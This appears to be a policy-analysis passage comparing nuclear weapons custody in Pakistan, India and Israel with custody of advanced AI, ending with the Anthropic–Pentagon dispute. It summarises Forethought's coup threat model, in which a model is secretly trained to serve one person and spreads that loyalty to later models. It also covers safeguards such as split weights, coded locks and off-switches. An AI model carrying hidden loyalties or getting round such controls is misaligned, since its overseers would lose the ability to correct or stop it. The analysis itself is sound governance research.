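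Pakistan's cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, approved a National AI Policy on 30 July 2025 that the civilian ministry for information technology is in charge of. Dawn's *Federal cabinet approves National AI Policy 2025* reports a target of training a million AI professionals by 2030, while Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance* (2025), whose reporter saw the text, gives the date as 2027. The policy also creates a national AI fund, and an AI council is to oversee the work, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan Approves National AI Policy 2025 to Boost Youth Employment*. These plans cover skills, money and public services, and do not establish that any ministry has a powerful model or the computers to train one.

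The air force started earlier, opening the Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in August 2020. Profit's *PAF establishes center for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Mujahid Anwar Khan, then the air chief, as saying the centre would lead the country's AI development for both military and civilian purposes. CENTAIC now belongs to the air force's technology park, and Second to None's *CENTAIC’s Transformation Under PAF NASTP* (2024) describes the centre as a bridge between universities, industry and government.

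It is unclear what the centre has built. When it opened, *Pakistan Air Force Delves into Artificial Intelligence Development* (2020), from the defence news site Quwa, noted that the scope of its work was unknown. Five years later, Zee News' *Operation Sindoor Fallout* still described CENTAIC as largely out of public view. There is no reliable public account of which models it uses, how many processors it has or who supplied them.

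Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in India's lower house, told parliament in July 2025 that Pakistan had set up CENTAIC with Chinese help and that it linked the two countries' air forces. He was criticising the Indian government for failing to notice. Zee News reports no evidence for the claim, but it is plausible, because Khan said in 2020 that the centre would allow Pakistan to sign research agreements with other countries, and American licensing gives Pakistan more reason than India or Israel to buy chips from China. Chinese companies may be able to shut down the centre's systems if they host or maintain them, but nobody has shown that they do either.

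In AI, as with nuclear weapons, Pakistan's civilians have a formal policy role while the armed forces have capabilities that outsiders cannot inspect. But the air force took the lead in AI, while the army dominates the nuclear programme. CENTAIC also has no known legal power over civilian AI laboratories, unlike the SPD, which supervises the nuclear laboratories.

The army may still be able to direct the air force's work. As Chief of Defence Forces, Field Marshal Munir could presumably decide how the air force uses AI in operations, even though air force officers would keep running the computers.

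## How far the nuclear cases can guide AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. They cover early attempts to control a new technology, great-power rivalry, international bodies, and domestic safety rules. Custody of the technology within a country is not among these subjects, and the works on domestic rules mainly examine nuclear power stations and other civil industries. Pakistan, India and Israel offer evidence on this neglected subject, provided that advanced AI resembles a nuclear weapon in the ways that matter for custody.

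### The case for the comparison

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, begins with the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and engineers to carry out his orders. They can stop him if enough of them refuse. An AI system that surpassed human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking could do much of their work. A president might then insist that military robots obey him personally. The head of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve him, and have it build the same loyalty into later models, including ones the army buys. A few officials might keep the best model to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

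Plotters could seize power while controlling only part of the army. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening.

If this is right, who holds advanced AI matters even more than who holds nuclear weapons. A general cannot sensibly use a nuclear weapon against a parliament in his own capital. Pakistan's army gains power at home from its arsenal mainly through the budgets, laboratories and secrets that come with it, whereas advanced AI could help its holder defeat domestic rivals directly.

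Governments also have reasons to build AI in secret, as they built the bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. It also quotes a US commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) refers to Los Alamos, the secret town where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs, and argues that guarding weights from foreign governments would require unprecedented security.

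A project guarded that closely would give control of a powerful technology to a few people whom parliament and the press could not observe. Israel did much the same in the 1960s and, by Cohen's account, became a nuclear power without anyone deciding that it should. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AI Project?* concludes that merging Western AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this conclusion very uncertain. A single project would also leave nobody outside it with enough expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties.

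No one has yet carried out such a coup, and the systems Forethought described in April 2025 were far more capable than any that existed then. Models have improved quickly since. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The forum essay *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* predicts that rivals and then free models will catch up, and that a smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure. This supports only part of Forethought's argument, because disrupting networks is much easier than governing a country.

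### The case against it

If a thief steals the core of a nuclear weapon, its owner can see that it is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials, with AI models, which "spread cheaply" once someone has released the weights.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, compares bomb material with computing power in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, so inspectors can account for them and know roughly how much is dangerous. Nobody can set a similar threshold for computing power, because data, training methods and design also affect what a model can do.

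The closest nuclear precedent for stolen weights is A. Q. Khan's trade in centrifuge drawings. Khan's customers still had to build and run the centrifuges, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs only computers. Hatz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that an equally secure AI project would leak key ideas at a similar rate and that rivals would stay close behind.

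The two technologies also differ in how often people use them. A country can keep pits and aircraft apart for fifty years because it needs them together only in a war. The delay in bringing them together can even be useful, as it was for Israel's ministers in 1973, and a speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' round table said that slow responses can help to calm a nuclear crisis. But an army that uses a model to summarise radio traffic needs it every hour of the day. Many people also end up with access to a model's weights, because it takes many teams to train one (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

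Private companies build most advanced AI. The round table's report puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, most of it private. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online essay, points out that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, and that governments mostly just buy them. An article in Lawfare rejects the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and expects it to be useful across many fields. If they are right, a country may never have a single custodian for AI of the kind Israel had in the Minhal and Pakistan has in the SPD.

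AI could also replace the people who can refuse an order, and nuclear safeguards depend on those people. In 1973 Golda Meir could stop Moshe Dayan's preparations because Shalheveth Freier would follow her orders. In South Africa, either of two ministers could have declined to pass on his codes. If software did these jobs, whoever trained it would largely determine what it refused to do. This makes nuclear safeguards harder to copy, but it also increases the danger at home, which is a reason to take the warning about coups seriously.

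Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also informative. The safeguards that Pakistan, India, Israel and South Africa used are specific enough for this kind of comparison.

### Nuclear safeguards and their AI counterparts

No country is known to have tried all of these measures on a powerful model, so the last column is a judgement.

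| Nuclear safeguard | Nearest AI counterpart | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts kept apart | Several holders each keep part of the encrypted weights | Until they unlock the model, or longer if it can run in pieces |
| Two-person rule | Two people must approve copying or changing a model | For rare acts, but not for everyday use |
| Coded lock | Weights that are useless without a key | Against some thieves, but not against whoever has the key |
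| Decision by two ministers | Several officials must approve an attack or a new model | For a few large decisions, if the machines follow the rule |
| Civilian custodian | A ministry or company runs the model and the army asks for access | Only while the army has no equally good model of its own |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed plan for splitting up a model's encrypted weights. The United States and eight other founding countries would each keep a part, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The paper presents the plan as work in progress and adds the condition "if technically feasible". A single government could try the same thing by dividing the weights among a ministry, the army and a parliamentary committee.

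Once the holders agree, someone has to load the decrypted weights of an ordinary model into a data centre's computers to run it, and whoever controls the building might copy the weights or refuse to lock them up again. India faces a similar problem when a submarine leaves port with complete missiles. In response, the plan gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut the data centres down. A switch could stop a seized data centre from working, but it could not disable a copy of the weights that someone had already taken elsewhere.

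*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes keeping the model in pieces even while it runs. Each participant's computers handle only one part of the calculation and pass the result on. The pieces keep changing together, so they fit at any one moment, but a piece saved on Monday does not fit one saved on Tuesday. A participant who collected pieces over time would have a model that did not work. The method assumes that no participant, or group of participants working together secretly, has anything like the computing power the whole project needs. That may be true if the participants are many small companies, but a large army could have enough.

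Suppose that India's IT ministry, its army and the DRDO each ran a third of a model in this way. Each would have a veto, because it could stop the model by switching off its own machines. But the DRDO's computers would receive only long lists of numbers, and its staff could not easily tell a request to translate a manual from a request to plan illegal arrests, whereas officials who guard a weapon's pit know what a request for it means. The DRDO could therefore block only everything or nothing, and it would be under great pressure to block nothing, because every department would need the model for its daily work.

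Two-person rules are easier to apply to AI. Forethought suggests that AI companies require several people's permission before anyone uses a model without its guardrails, the safeguards against harmful requests. It also suggests that several people review all the code that goes into a new model, and that different teams control different stages of the work. These acts, like opening a vault, are rare enough for people to check. Nobody could check every question from millions of users, so Forethought recommends recording how people use the models and reviewing the records later.

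The rule fails if AI systems take over the reviewers' jobs and one executive controls those systems, because that executive would then control both signatures. Forethought wants human teams to stay in charge of the separate stages even when AI could do all the work. It also wants security that can stop the most senior people in a company. Pakistan learned from Khan that it needed such security. Panda suggests that armies vet the people who operate AI systems, as the United States vets those who work with nuclear weapons, though he notes that the American programme has had lapses.

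Engineers have developed several kinds of coded lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes methods that make a model guess almost at random unless the user has the right key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes publishing a model in one file, with some abilities open to anyone and the rest only to authorised users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests having AI chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer could then test the model on approved machines, but would need a key from an outside body to run it elsewhere.

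All of these locks would make stolen weights less useful, but they must withstand more than a permissive action link does. A bomb's lock allows only a few tries, whereas a thief with a copied file can work on it for months and start again with another copy if he damages it. A bomb's code also permits one explosion, while a model's key may permit every use of the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says that its lock does not prevent insiders from misusing the model after training. Pakistan has the same problem, because the SPD both stores the warheads and releases the codes. A newer AI power might also have to design its own locks. Hatz cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries need a good deal of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, since sharing it can expose their secrets.

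Israel's rule that two ministers must take nuclear decisions together suits a choice a government makes once in a generation. Forethought proposes something similar for autonomous weapons. Several people would have to approve an order to a large group of weapons, more would have to approve a larger change of aims, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. A government could also require two ministers to approve a new military AI model before the army uses it.

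In 1973 a human custodian knew that the prime minister had refused. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise by itself that an order lacked a signature, and would do so only if its makers had built it to. Forethought admits that it is hard to specify how such a system should behave when two authorities disagree about the law. Someone might also have secretly trained the weapons to serve him, so Forethought suggests an off-switch that people could use if the machines attempted a coup. The switch would follow simple fixed instructions rather than rely on the model's judgement. As with the bomb, people would still have to decide who may use it.

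### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Civilian custodians can restrain an army only if they can withhold something from it. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense tested how far a private company can do this.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual rules for the military but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two remaining rules. He argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance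 that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March.

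Anthropic had much less control than the word "veto" suggests. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if officials had broken its two rules. Those rules existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. In nuclear terms, the Pentagon already had use capability, and Anthropic had only a legal claim to limit that use. Microsoft had more control when it cut off Israel's Unit 8200, because the services ran on Microsoft's own computers.

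Anthropic could withhold the next model. The court found that nobody can update Claude like ordinary software, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. So if a supplier stops delivering new models, the customer's model soon falls behind, but the customer can keep using it for whatever it likes and buy a better one from a competitor.

The Pentagon had a more substantial complaint about delay. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its rules. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage rules. Still, an officer who has to call a supplier during an attack has the same problem as an Indian missile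 crew waiting for a code, and a government would reasonably want to know who at the supplier would take the call.

Two courts have ruled on the dispute, under different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but confirmed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

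On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of Anthropic's model and the government's distrust of the company were enough to justify the decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

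The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The government's supporters make a serious argument about democracy. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military cannot rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a vital product. Freier's role in Israel was different because he kept the pits on behalf of the elected prime minister and helped her overrule a minister. Anthropic tried to limit the elected government, and voters cannot dismiss Anthropic's executives.

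But a safeguard against coups has to limit leaders as well as soldiers, and India's and Israel's civilian custodians offered little protection against a reckless prime minister. Forethought had recommended contracts that give both companies and governments a say, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports this narrowly, since Anthropic never gave up its two rules. It also shows that a government can instead exclude the company and frighten others. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If other suppliers draw that conclusion, few will set conditions, and the army will be left as the only custodian of the AI it uses.

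### What to expect in newer AI powers

The two explanations of nuclear custody, domestic politics and outside threats, can also produce predictions about a country that is acquiring its first very capable AI models. The predictions below are inferences from a few nuclear histories, and nobody has tested them.

| Newer AI power | If domestic politics decides | If outside threats decide |
|---|---|---|
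| Dominant army | The army gets its own models and computers, whatever civilian policy says | Units facing a stronger enemy may use AI weapons without asking headquarters |
| Weak army | Ministries, scientists or companies run the best models, and the army asks for access | Civilians give the army its own models early if a stronger enemy is near, and otherwise late |
| Secret programme | A small group under the leader has the models, and its successors inherit them | Fear of an enemy explains the programme, and a foreign supplier may limit it |

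A dominant army could gain control of AI more easily than Pakistan's army gained control of the bomb. General Zia had to overthrow a government to control the nuclear programme, but an army can buy computers and download a model without a coup. Civilians would also find it harder to take control back. Inspectors could at least count the pits if the generals handed over their warheads, but nobody could be sure that the generals had not kept a copy of a model they handed over.

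In a country with a weak army, domestic politics would favour the Indian pattern, in which civilians are in charge and keep officers at a distance. But India's politicians could exclude soldiers from nuclear work because the army had nowhere else to get a bomb core. An army that can buy AI from a company is harder to exclude, so civilians could probably deny it only the very best models and the largest data centres. India already gives its service chiefs a place on the defence ministry's AI council, which fits this weaker prediction.

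The threat explanation is more useful for understanding autonomous weapons than custody of models. A government that expects an enemy to jam its radios has a reason to let drones choose targets without an operator's approval, just as Pakistan may let its Nasr batteries fire early. By this reasoning, a country that fears invasion, whether governed by generals or civilians, will give up human control of such weapons sooner than a safe one.

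A secret AI programme would probably resemble Israel's early nuclear one, with a few scientists and officials who answer to the leader and a parliament that knows little. The leader might depend on the only people who understand the system, as Levi Eshkol did. The programme would be hard to hide if it needed a very large data centre and thousands of foreign chips. A government could more easily hide its use of a model, for instance by running it among an intelligence agency's ordinary computers. The supplier of the chips might have some influence over the programme, as the United States had over Israel's storage rules, but only if it knew or suspected what the chips were for.

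Israel already shows the limits of such predictions. Its army trains and runs its own AI models, yet by Cohen's account civilians kept the nuclear pits. The army has been influential throughout, so the balance between soldiers and civilians cannot by itself explain both arrangements. The technology must be part of the reason, since the army could buy processors and train models without taking anything from a civilian agency. A harder test of the domestic explanation would be a country where the army dominates politics but civilians have the only copy of the best model. If the generals accepted that for years, the explanation would fail for AI.
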